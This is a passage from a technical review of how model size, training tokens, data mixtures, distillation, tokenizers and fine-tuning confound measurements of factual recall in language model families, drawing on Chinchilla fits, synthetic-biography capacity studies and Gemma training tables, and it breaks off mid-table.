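Pythia has weaknesses as a test of knowledge. Biderman and colleagues prioritized consistency over performance, so they made some design choices that developers generally avoid in small models, although they found no sign that these hurt performance. The corpus holds 334 billion tokens, slightly more than the models processed, so a count over the whole corpus includes some text that no standard Pythia model was trained on. A second version of the suite was trained on a corpus with near-duplicates removed, but that corpus held only 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times. According to Lesci and colleagues, earlier work had found unstable training in the 70-million and 160-million parameter models, and the smallest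 models strongly influence a fitted slope. Because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, the smallest had over 4,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 25.

Later suites have done more to extend this design than to add evidence on factual recall. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used their Chinese suite to study reading times. Fully open families such as OLMo publish their training text along with the weights, so researchers can count how often a fact appears instead of guessing. But the models in an open family may still be trained on different numbers of tokens, as OLMo's were.

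### Counting the bits a model stores

Even when every model in a suite is trained on the same natural corpus, nobody knows exactly how many facts that corpus contains. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing people whose attributes are drawn at random from fixed lists. The number of bits needed to specify an attribute is then the base-2 logarithm of the number of options in its list.

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
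|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| City of work | fixed by employer | 0 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

A model must also learn which names exist. Allen-Zhu and Li picked N names from 160 million possible ones, which adds about log₂(160,000,000 / N) bits per person. For a million people, this is 7.3 bits each, which brings the total a perfect model stores to about 54.9 million bits.

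Most models are imperfect, and the measure subtracts whatever they are unsure of:

bits stored = N × (log₂ 160,000,000 − name loss) + N × (47.6 − attribute loss)

Both losses are in bits, summed over the tokens that carry the name or the attributes, excluding filler such as "She spent her early years in". A model that has narrowed each person's birth city to two equally likely candidates has a loss of one bit per person for that attribute. If it assigns equal probability to all 200 cities, the loss is 7.6 bits, and the attribute adds nothing to the estimate of what the model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, up to small terms, a model must store at least this estimated amount to reach the given losses on random data. Dividing the estimate by the parameter count gives bits per parameter.

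"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, mostly variants of OpenAI's GPT-2, on synthetic biographies of up to 10 million people. Each model saw each fact 1,000 times. The best models at each size stored at least 2 bits of information per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When the biographies contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of them. Depth and width made little difference to how much a model of a given size stored.

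The exact number of bits per parameter depends on definitions, including which parameters are counted. The biographies use only 3,275 different tokens, so Allen-Zhu and Li left the unused rows of the embedding table out of the count, which reduces the smallest standard GPT-2 from 124 million parameters to 88 million. A later estimate by Morris and colleagues, which Li cites, is about 3.6 bits per parameter for similar models. For comparing sizes, the exact figure matters less than the fact that it stays the same as models grow.

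One pass through a corpus can include many exposures to the same fact. A statement of the United States capital might appear a thousand times in Wikipedia and a million times in a large web crawl. Capacity halves when exposures fall from 1,000 to 100, so a corpus affects how much a model can store as well as which facts are available to it.

Fact frequency also determines whether architecture matters. At 1,000 exposures per fact, GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs stored about the same amount, and even removing every feed-forward network from GPT-2 made no difference. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as the LLaMA and Mistral designs, a gap that could mean 90% accuracy instead of 70%. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap to LLaMA and Mistral's gated feed-forward networks, which are harder to train. Removing GPT-2's feed-forward networks at 100 exposures reduced storage by a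 factor of more than 1.5. Mixture-of-experts models also fall further behind dense ones when exposures are few. So if a model family changes architecture partway up its size range, the change could go unnoticed on a test of famous facts but distort the slope on a test of moderately rare ones.

Wording also matters, so two corpora can state a fact equally often and leave a model with very different accuracy. In one version of the data, each biography used the same sentences every time, and capacity was still close to 2 bits per parameter. But earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li had shown that models can memorize such text and still be almost unable to answer questions about it, while models trained on varied wording could answer them. They tested this by training a model further on questions and answers about half of the people and then asking it about the other half.

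Adding junk text had the largest effects. Allen-Zhu and Li made useful biographies one eighth of the tokens and filled the rest with junk. The table gives the capacity for useful facts, relative to a model that had 100 exposures and no junk.

| Other seven eighths of the text | Exposures to useful facts | Relative capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million other random people | 100 | about 1/20 |
| 100 million other random people | 300 | about 1/3 |
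| 100 million other random people | 600 | about 1/1.5 |
| 100 million other random people | 1,000 | about 1/1.3 |
| The same, with a marker on useful text | 100 | about 1/2 |
| The same, with a marker on useful text | 300 | about 1 |
| 1,000 people, repeated endlessly | 100 | about 1 |

The marker is a single special token placed before every useful biography, much as a web address might precede an article. The model learned to favour the text that followed it without being given the marker's meaning. Matching fact frequency is therefore not enough to match two corpora, because the surrounding text can change capacity by a factor of 20. Even leaving the source's address on each page could shift a comparison between model families.

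By these figures, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all of English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. Real models of that size still miss many trivia questions, most likely because ordinary training text states most facts too rarely, and surrounds them with too much other material, for models to come near their capacity.

### The same text at different sizes

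Training every size on the same data removes the confound, but the same data can still affect each size differently. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 synthetic biographies into a large collection of educational web pages. They trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. Small models recalled almost nothing from the biographies, but past a certain size, recall jumped to more than 60%. That size was smaller when biographies made up a larger share of the text.

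The share of training tokens that came from biographies also had a threshold. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when that share was 25% or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. When the dataset contained 1.28 million biographies, the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model stayed near zero at a 30% share and reached 80% at a 40% share. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

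When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy was still near zero after training 16 times longer, by which point it had processed each biography about 3,000 times. Lack of capacity can't explain this if the attributes had as many possible values as in Allen-Zhu and Li's data. The biographies would then contain about 18 million bits, and the model's 19 million non-embedding parameters could store about twice that at 2 bits each.

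Gu and colleagues explain the jump as a matter of how a model allocates its capacity. Training lowers the average loss over the whole mixture, so capacity goes wherever it lowers that average most. Suppose a model has M bits of capacity and uses m of them on web text. The loss on web text falls by a power law, C + A × m^(−α), so each extra bit helps less than the one before. The facts behave differently. Each bit spent on them lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has stored them all. If r is the share of biographies in the mixture and p is how often each fact comes up within them, the two gains from one more bit are

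- web text: (1 − r) × α × A × m^(−α−1)
- facts: r × p

In a small model, the gain from web text is larger for every bit available, and the best policy is to learn no biographies at all. As the model grows, the gain from web text shrinks until the two are equal, which happens at

M* = [(1 − r) × α × A / (r × p)]^(1/(1+α))

Every further bit of capacity then goes to the biographies until the model has learned all of them. If they need few bits compared with M*, a modest increase in model size takes recall from none of the biographies to nearly all of them. The argument assumes a perfectly trained model, which real models are not, but it explains both thresholds and the failure of longer training.

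The formula also implies that the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall in proportion to M^(−(1+α)). To test this, Gu and colleagues built a set of 10,000 biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others, and recorded the frequency at which each model's accuracy dropped below 80%. They expected an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text and measured 1.152. At the measured value, a model ten times larger learns facts that are about 14 times rarer.

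This suggests why accuracy on real tests rises smoothly even if each fact has its own sharp threshold. Imagine a test whose questions are spread evenly over seven orders of magnitude in fact frequency. Each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the threshold by 1.152 orders, which lets the model answer another 16.5% of the questions. Accuracy therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, with a slope of 16.5 points. This is close to the 15.9 that Li reports, but only because the example assumes a range of seven orders. With a range of four, the slope would be 29, so the slope depends on the questions as much as on the models.

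By the same arithmetic, a corpus of fixed length that states every fact twice as often helps a model as much as 83% more parameters would. Suppose a developer trains a small model on an ordinary corpus and a model ten times larger on a corpus twice as dense in facts. The slope on the imaginary test rises from 16.5 points to 20.8, and no one could tell why from the scores alone.

Gu and colleagues note that real corpora such as Wikipedia mix simple facts with complicated ones, which may have different thresholds. They looked for the pattern by testing released base models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of varying fame. Since they couldn't count facts in the training text, they used the monthly views of each entity's Wikipedia page. In all three families, the popularity at which a model reached 60% accuracy generally fell as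 a power of its size, but the exponent differed between families. The result supports the theory's general power-law form more than any particular exponent.

The theory also predicts that removing some of the facts can increase the number a model learns, because the remaining ones then appear more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this. When they kept a random 25%, 50% or 56% of the 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 24%, 37% and 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. They also added compact restatements of name, birth date and occupation to real Wikipedia biographies, and a 410-million-parameter model learned up to 20 times as many facts from the same share of the training text. This counts against the more pessimistic view of Kandpal and colleagues, who doubted that larger or more varied datasets would help much with rare facts.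 Collecting more of the same web pages may not help, but rewriting text to repeat rare facts can.

### Predicting recall from the corpus

If frequency and size largely determine recall, a researcher with access to the corpus should be able to predict a model's answers before training it. *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with models of 1.6, 7 and 13 billion parameters, which the researchers pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens at a cost of $560,000. They searched the 2.3 billion paragraphs of training text for 12,468 facts, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as NVIDIA, headquarters and Santa Clara.

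Counting the paragraphs that mention both subject and object is a reasonable start, but common words often appear together by chance. The word "Apple" turns up in many contexts that have nothing to do with the company's headquarters, which the researchers think makes that fact harder to recall than NVIDIA's. They therefore used a form of mutual information, which compares how often the pair appears together with how often it would do so by chance:

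I = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

Here P(s) and P(o) are the shares of paragraphs that mention the subject and the object, and P(s, o) is the share that mentions both. The logarithm of I is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then raised to the power 1 + 1/Φ, where Φ is the model's size in billions of parameters.

To measure recall, they asked each model about each fact in 20 wordings, 20 times per wording, and averaged the results. They also tested TinyLlama, an outside model with 1.1 billion parameters that was trained on part of the same text. The full score accounted for 84% to 86% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 68% to 75% for simple co-occurrence. These figures are for averages over groups of facts with similar scores. For individual facts, the typical error was 21 to 24 percentage points, so the method predicts a model's accuracy on a large set of questions much better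 than whether it will answer a given one correctly.

The study reports the fit separately for each model. Within one model, the exponent 1 + 1/Φ is constant, so it can change the shape of the curve but not the order in which the score ranks the facts. A good fit at each size is therefore weak evidence that the formula captures the difference between sizes. At 13 billion parameters, including size improved the fit only from 0.840 to 0.844.

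The formula also implies that increasing model size soon stops helping. A fact with a rescaled score of 0.5 gets 0.32 in the 1.6-billion-parameter model, 0.45 in the 7-billion model and 0.47 in the 13-billion model, and it can never get more than 0.5. Li's data do not fit that limit, because accuracy keeps rising up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The study shows more firmly how much of the variation within a model comes from its corpus.

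The better of two corpora for a small model may also be the better one for a large model. If so, changing the corpus might shift the whole curve of performance against model size up or down, without the curves for different corpora crossing. Magnusson and colleagues tested this in *DataDecide* (2025) by training models of many sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora. For about 80% of pairs of corpora, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at 1 billion.

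That is good enough to make small trial runs useful, but one pair in five still reverses over less than a tenfold increase in size. The scores also come from general benchmarks, which average over facts of many frequencies. For a narrow body of knowledge, the threshold effect makes reversals more likely. A small model may learn nothing from a specialist source that makes up a tiny share of the text, while a larger model learns most of it. Such small shares are normal. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of the tokens in the OLMo 2 family's pretraining text. A developer who compares corpora on small models could then drop a source that would have helped the large one.

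### Why released families are not matched suites

Models released as a family often differ in training data as well as size, even though they share a developer and a name. Developers want the small models to be useful on cheap hardware, so they have reason to improve them with methods the largest model doesn't need, and they may use the largest model to do so.

One method is distillation, which trains a small model to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to every possible next token. In ordinary pretraining, a model learns only from the token that actually comes next. After a phrase about Dante's birthplace, for example, the text supplies one word, while the larger model's probabilities also show how likely other cities are. The small model therefore gets more information from each exposure, and some of it may come from text that only the larger model has processed. The other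 common method is pruning, in which the developer removes layers or weights from a trained large model and then trains what is left, often with distillation. A pruned model starts with some of the large model's knowledge instead of with random weights.

Both methods raise the accuracy of the smaller models in a family and so flatten the slope. Suppose a tenfold increase in parameters alone raises accuracy by 10 points, and distillation adds 4 points to the smaller of two models that differ tenfold in size. The fitted slope is then 6 points per tenfold increase instead of 10.

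Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) describes a model family with two opposite biases. Google distilled the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models from a larger one but trained the 27-billion model in the ordinary way, which makes scores rise less steeply with size. It also trained the three models on 2, 8 and 13 trillion tokens respectively, which makes scores rise more steeply. Three scores are too few to separate the two effects. Meta relied even more on larger models to make the 1-billion and 3-billion models in Llama 3.2 (2024). It pruned them from an 8-billion model of the previous release, then trained them using that model and a 70-billion one.

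Gu and colleagues assumed that the models in each family they tested had probably trained on similar data mixtures. The Gemma-2 models could have trained on similar text and still not be matched across sizes, which may partly explain why the rates differed between families. A researcher fitting a slope within a family should first find out how the developer made each size and exclude any that were derived from a larger model, though in many families this leaves too few sizes to fit a line.

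## Equal tokens, equal tokens per parameter or equal compute

A developer who trains every size on the same corpus still has to choose how much of it each model processes. Papers often describe their models as matched on training tokens, but there are several ways to match them, and each answers a different question:

- If every size trains on the same number of tokens (equal D), the comparison measures what extra parameters add when the text stays the same.
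- If every size gets the same number of tokens per parameter (equal D/N), a model ten times larger also processes ten times as much text, and the comparison measures the combined benefit.
- If every size gets the same training compute (equal 6ND), a model ten times larger processes a tenth of the text. This comparison tells a developer with a fixed budget whether to spend it on parameters or on tokens.
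- If every size trains until its recall stops rising, the comparison measures how many facts each size can hold.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known formula for putting numbers on these choices comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final loss to

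L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A / N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B / D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The formula takes its name from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that the group trained to test its conclusions.

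A model with 1 billion parameters has a parameter penalty of 0.354, and one with 10 billion has a parameter penalty of 0.162. If both train on 300 billion tokens, they have the same token penalty, and the larger model's loss is 0.19 lower. If both train on 20 tokens per parameter, the smaller model gets 20 billion tokens and a token penalty of 0.536, while the larger gets 200 billion tokens and a token penalty of 0.281. The difference in loss is then 0.45, and more than half of it comes from the larger model's additional training text.

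The original constants were slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann's group confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. Its published paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit worse.

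| Matched quantity | Tokens, 1B model | Tokens, 10B model | Loss gap, original constants | Loss gap, re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Tokens per parameter (20) | 20 billion | 200 billion | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Compute (1.8 × 10²¹ operations) | 300 billion | 30 billion | −0.04 | 0.02 |

A positive gap means the larger model has the lower loss. The new constants barely change the equal-token gap but reverse the sign of the equal-compute gap. At a fixed compute budget, a larger model trains on less text, so loss falls and then rises as model size increases. Under the re-estimated formula, the best size for this budget is about 3.8 billion parameters. The two models lie on opposite sides of that minimum, so a straight line through them is a poor guide to how loss changes with size. With ten times the compute, the larger model's loss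 is lower by 0.07 under the original constants and by 0.12 under the new ones.

Hoffmann and colleagues also made an equal-compute comparison at full scale. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, had trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train a quarter as many parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher. A line through these two models falls by more than 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters. (The optimizer and the data mixture also differed a little.)

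The fitting error also affected later work. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that, for Gopher's compute budget, the original formula recommends a model with 40 billion parameters, while a fit to models trained on the C4 corpus recommends 70 billion. Most of this difference probably came from the faulty fit rather than the change in training text, because Besiroglu and colleagues' constants for the original corpus give about 72 billion.

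Because the formula simply adds the two penalties, it implies that the equal-token gap between two sizes is the same at any number of tokens. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two sets of training runs, one of 404 and one of 134, and found that extra parameters help more when there is more text. By their estimates, ten times as many tokens makes an additional parameter about 35% more useful. They therefore raise the sum of the two penalties to a power k before adding E:

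L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

On their own runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. The simpler formula did worst on lopsided combinations, such as a small model trained on very many tokens, which is how developers now train most small models. An equal-token slope is therefore incomplete without the token count at which the researcher measured it.

Despite these corrections, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the original guidance on dividing compute between parameters and tokens. But the Chinchilla formula predicts loss less accurately the further a run's compute exceeds that of the runs used to fit it, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026).

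### From loss gaps to accuracy gaps

A loss gap of 0.19 means that the larger model gives the actual next token about 21% more probability on average (geometric mean), and a gap of 0.45 means about 56% more. Test accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls, so the same gap corresponds to many points in the middle of the curve and few at either end.

Suppose that accuracy equals 1 / (1 + exp(5 × (L − L₀))), where L₀ is the loss at which a model answers half the questions. The two models from the example, with the original constants, then differ as follows:

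| Test | Gap at equal tokens | Gap at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Easier (L₀ = 2.2) | 24 points | 45 points |
| Harder (L₀ = 1.9) | 14 points | 21 points |

The loss gap at 20 tokens per parameter is 2.3 times the gap at equal tokens. The accuracy gap is 1.9 times as large on the easier test and 1.4 times on the harder one.

A more basic problem for factual questions is that the formula doesn't account for whether a model has processed the relevant passage at all. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla's training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times in 1.4 trillion tokens. With the same mixture, any model trained on 300 billion tokens would process about 73% of Wikipedia. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model would process 5% of it and a 10-billion-parameter model 49%. The smaller model would fail on facts that appear only in Wikipedia mostly because it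 had never seen them.

### How facts build up over training

Two studies have measured how recall depends on model size and repetition. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, used a table of 10 million real companies, with fields such as founding date and legal representative. They trained models with 20 million to 500 million parameters to produce the value of a given field for a given company. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts of which it could reproduce more than 95% exactly.

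With the number of epochs (passes through the facts) held fixed, capacity rose in a straight line with parameter count. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million non-embedding parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. For a model of fixed size, capacity rose with the number of epochs and then levelled off at about 1,000:

C = C* − a × exp(−b × epochs)

Here C is the number of facts, C* is the limit, and a and b are fitted constants. To check the limit, Lu and colleagues trained the model on 10% more facts than C*, and it still hadn't memorized them all after 3,000 epochs. With fewer than about 35 epochs of training, the model could memorize almost nothing to the required standard. This standard is stricter than Allen-Zhu and Li's measure, which gives credit for partly learned facts.

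If other sizes have a similar threshold, the number of training epochs largely determines how much size appears to matter. After a few epochs, no model memorizes anything, so there is no gap between sizes, but after 1,000 epochs a model with ten times the parameters holds ten times as many facts. Lu and colleagues plotted the effect of epochs for one size at a time, so it is unclear whether larger models reach their limit in fewer epochs.

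They also fitted a line to facts from Wikidata, a public database, and estimated that memorizing all 15 billion of them over 100 epochs would take a trillion non-embedding parameters, or about 67 parameters per fact. This extrapolates far beyond their models, which had at most half a billion parameters. The models also trained on isolated facts in a fixed wording, whereas ordinary pretraining mixes facts into other text.

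Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) came closer to ordinary training conditions in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining. They then resumed training on the original data, adding short passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some ten times verbatim, and some ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances. After each step, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the key phrase, both in the original sentence and in rewordings.

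Each time a passage appeared, the probability the model gave to the fact in it jumped, then partly fell back as training moved on to other text. The model learned a fact only by accumulating what was left of these jumps. The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion one, even at the same learning rate (the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights). But within each model, they were no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion.

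A larger model therefore seems to improve recall by learning more from each exposure, while a longer run adds exposures without making each one more effective. In an equal-token comparison, some of the larger model's advantage comes from this faster learning, even if neither model is near its capacity. In a comparison at equal tokens per parameter, the larger model also gets more exposures. Chang and colleagues compared only two sizes, so their data can't show how the size of the jump changes over a wider range of model sizes.

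They also suggest that a model can learn a fact only if the fact recurs within some maximum interval. If the model loses the whole gain from one exposure before the next, nothing accumulates. Training for longer on the same mixture wouldn't help, because the interval would stay the same. This is a hypothesis extrapolated from the rate at which the gains faded, but it agrees with Gu and colleagues' finding that much longer training did not help a small model recall its biographies.

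### Factual questions and code at equal compute

If facts take up storage that other skills do not need, the best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens should depend on the test. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, using nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Across these budgets they trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters, and within each budget the larger models got fewer tokens. For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the loss on the correct answers and found the model size where the curve was lowest.

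The best model size for factual questions, from sets such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, was larger than the size given by a general scaling law, while the best size for code was smaller. This may have been because the training data contained 58% knowledge-rich documents and only 20% code, so Roberts and colleagues retrained models at the smallest compute budget with different mixtures. A larger share of relevant text raised the best size for each skill, but at equal shares the best size was still larger for factual questions. The two sizes matched only when code was about 2.1 times as common as knowledge-rich text. Roberts and colleagues suspect that facts are harder to compress than code.

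An equal-compute comparison will therefore show a larger benefit from parameters on a trivia test than on a coding test. The size of this difference is uncertain for big models, because the advantage of extra parameters on factual questions was clearest at low compute budgets, and the experiment with different mixtures used only the lowest budget. The experiments also measured loss on the answers, not accuracy.

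### What developers actually do

Released families seldom follow any of these rules exactly. Google's *Gemma* (2024), *RecurrentGemma* (2024), *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) give the number of training tokens for each model size, as does *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on a Romanian-first family. The table uses the sizes in the models' names, except for Neurograf, whose sizes are calculated from its reported ratios. The last column gives δ, the slope of log D on log N in the omitted-variable formula. This slope is 0 for equal tokens and 1 for equal tokens per parameter.

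| Family | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 2 / 7 | 3 / 6 | 1,500 / 857 | 0.55 |
| RecurrentGemma | 2 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 1,000 / 222 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 / 9 / 27 | 2 / 8 / 13 | 1,000 / 889 / 481 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 | 1 / 4 / 12 / 27 | 2 / 4 / 12 / 14 | 2,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 / 519 | 0.64 |
| Neurograf v1 | 0.17 / 0.58 / 1.5 / 3.2 / 6.0 | 0.131 each | 791 / 224 / 86 / 41 / 22 | 0 |

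In the three main Gemma generations, the larger models trained on more tokens but fewer tokens per parameter. A slope fitted to any of these families lies between the slope for equal tokens and the slope for equal tokens per parameter, so it can't be read as either. The token counts for Gemma 3 also include images. In the latest generation, the kind of data varies with size as well. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists audio among the training data for the three smallest models but not for the 26-billion and 31-billion-parameter models.

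RecurrentGemma's two sizes were trained on the same number of tokens, which is rare for a large developer, but two sizes are too few to check whether a line fits. Neurograf's developers trained five sizes on the same data in the same order, but they used larger batches for the larger models, so each training step processed more text. Batch size could affect recall. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size to a sixteenth, each exposure had a bigger immediate effect, but the model lost the gain much faster. The larger batches could therefore explain some of the larger Neurograf models' advantage on factual questions.

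Hoffmann and colleagues list four models from 2020 to 2022, including GPT-3 and Gopher, that had 175 billion to 530 billion parameters and were all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens, so comparing them is close to an equal-token comparison. Comparing models from different generations is riskier. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Meta trained Llama 2 on about 1.8 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion, so the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 differ almost ninefold in training tokens despite being nearly the same size.

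Models of the same size can also be trained on very different numbers of tokens. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) compares three models with about 135 million parameters. The one trained on 13 billion tokens averaged 41.5% on six general benchmarks, the one trained on 600 billion averaged 47.7%, and the one trained on 2 trillion averaged 49.2%. The models differ in data and training procedure as well, so token count may not explain the whole difference. But choosing a different one of the three could move the lower end of a line fitted to small models by almost 8 points.

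### Checkpoints as stand-ins for shorter runs

When a developer has released checkpoints, researchers can match token counts by taking one from the middle of a longer run. Such a checkpoint is usually worse than a model whose developer had planned to stop there, because its learning rate is still high. Hoffmann and colleagues tried learning-rate schedules up to five times longer than the run, and performance dropped clearly once the schedule exceeded the run's length by more than 25%.

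The resulting bias can go either way. Suppose a researcher wants to compare the Pythia models at equal tokens per parameter. The 12-billion-parameter model finished training at about 25, so its final checkpoint can be used. The 70-million-parameter model passed that ratio after only about 850 of its 143,000 steps. Comparing these two checkpoints understates the small model's ability and makes the slope too steep. If the researcher instead equalizes tokens by comparing a finished small model with an early checkpoint of a large one, the large model is at a disadvantage and the slope is too flat. Comparing checkpoints from the same step of each Pythia run is safer because every size is then at the same point in its schedule, though the penalty may still differ between sizes.

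The learning rate also affects how long a model retains facts. Chang and colleagues found that their latest checkpoint forgot repeated passages more slowly than the two earlier ones. The difference disappeared when they trained all three at the same constant learning rate. A model in the middle of its learning rate schedule therefore forgets recently learned facts faster than one near the end.

Developers may also save their best text for the end of training. Google trained RecurrentGemma on a broad mixture and then on a smaller, higher-quality set, so a checkpoint from before the switch would have missed the higher-quality set as well as the low learning rate. The reliable solution is to train a separate model for each token count, as Du and colleagues did. Hoffmann and colleagues used four schedule lengths for each model size.

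### Tokens from different tokenizers

Matching tokens across model families is even harder because their tokenizers differ. In Altıntaş and colleagues' experiment, a token averaged 4.71 bytes of text with Gemma-2's tokenizer and 2.78 bytes with the tokenizer of Comma, another open model.

This affects measurements of loss, because a model that predicts longer tokens has a harder task at each step. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. If a text has b bytes and the model gives its successive tokens the probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, then

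bits per byte = −(1/b) × Σ log₂ Pᵢ

Bits per byte equals the loss per token divided by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token. For example, a model with Comma's tokenizer and a loss of 2.0 per token has a score of 1.04 bits per byte. One with Gemma-2's tokenizer and a loss of 2.3 per token scores 0.70, so it predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested 50 small models covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, from about 8,000 to 82,000 tokens. Models with small vocabularies consistently ranked better by loss per token, whatever the language. The study concludes that bits per byte can be used to compare tokenizers on the same text but not to compare languages, since some scripts need up to three bytes for a character where English needs one.

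Bits per byte make losses comparable across tokenizers, but the models' training can still differ. Altıntaş and colleagues gave all 14 of their models the same number of tokens rather than the same text. They argue that with equal text, some models would train for many more steps than others, and the length of training strongly affects performance. There is also a strong case for equal text in a study of recall, because it gives every model the same number of exposures to each fact. With equal tokens, the model with the Comma tokenizer would be exposed to each fact only about 60% as often as the model with the Gemma-2 tokenizer. A careful study would report both the tokens and the bytes used in training.

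The tokenizer can also change test scores in ways that bits per byte doesn't capture. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) pretrained models that differed only in their tokenizers. General properties, such as how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary, best predicted bits per byte. Task accuracy depended more on details such as how the tokenizer splits numbers and line breaks. Two models with equal bits per byte may therefore differ in accuracy on questions that involve numbers.

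### When longer pretraining hurts

More pretraining tokens have so far made base models better, or at least no worse, but this does not always hold after fine-tuning, a common form of post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and about the same as the 1.5-trillion-token version.

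The comparison relies on checkpoints from a single run, which differ in learning rate. Springer and colleagues therefore trained new models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. They added random noise of a fixed strength to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions, and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Past a certain number of tokens, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

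OLMo's 1-billion-parameter model got worse after fine-tuning when it had been pretrained on more than about 2,500 tokens per parameter. No such decline was found in the 7-billion model at up to 3 trillion tokens. This is unsurprising if the number of tokens per parameter determines when the decline begins, because the 7-billion model would need 17.5 trillion tokens to reach the same ratio. Two sizes are not enough to establish such a rule, and the point at which the decline begins also depends on how heavily the developer fine-tunes the model.

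In a family trained on equal tokens, the smallest models have the most tokens per parameter and so may lose the most in fine-tuning. Scores would then rise more steeply with model size in the fine-tuned versions than in the base models, even though both had learned the same things from the pretraining text. The benchmarks in the OLMo experiment mostly tested reasoning and common sense, so the effect on factual recall could be smaller or larger. Researchers can check for this effect by testing the base and fine-tuned versions of each size on the same questions.

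## Tuning and architecture at each size

Developers who match text and tokens across sizes still have to choose settings for the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. These include the learning rate, the batch size (the number of tokens processed at each step) and the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. The best settings change with size, so if every model is trained with the same ones, the fitted slope partly measures how well those settings suit each model.

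Larger models generally need lower learning rates and larger batches. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tried many combinations on small models and fitted a rule for each setting:

| Parameters | Learning rate | Batch size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
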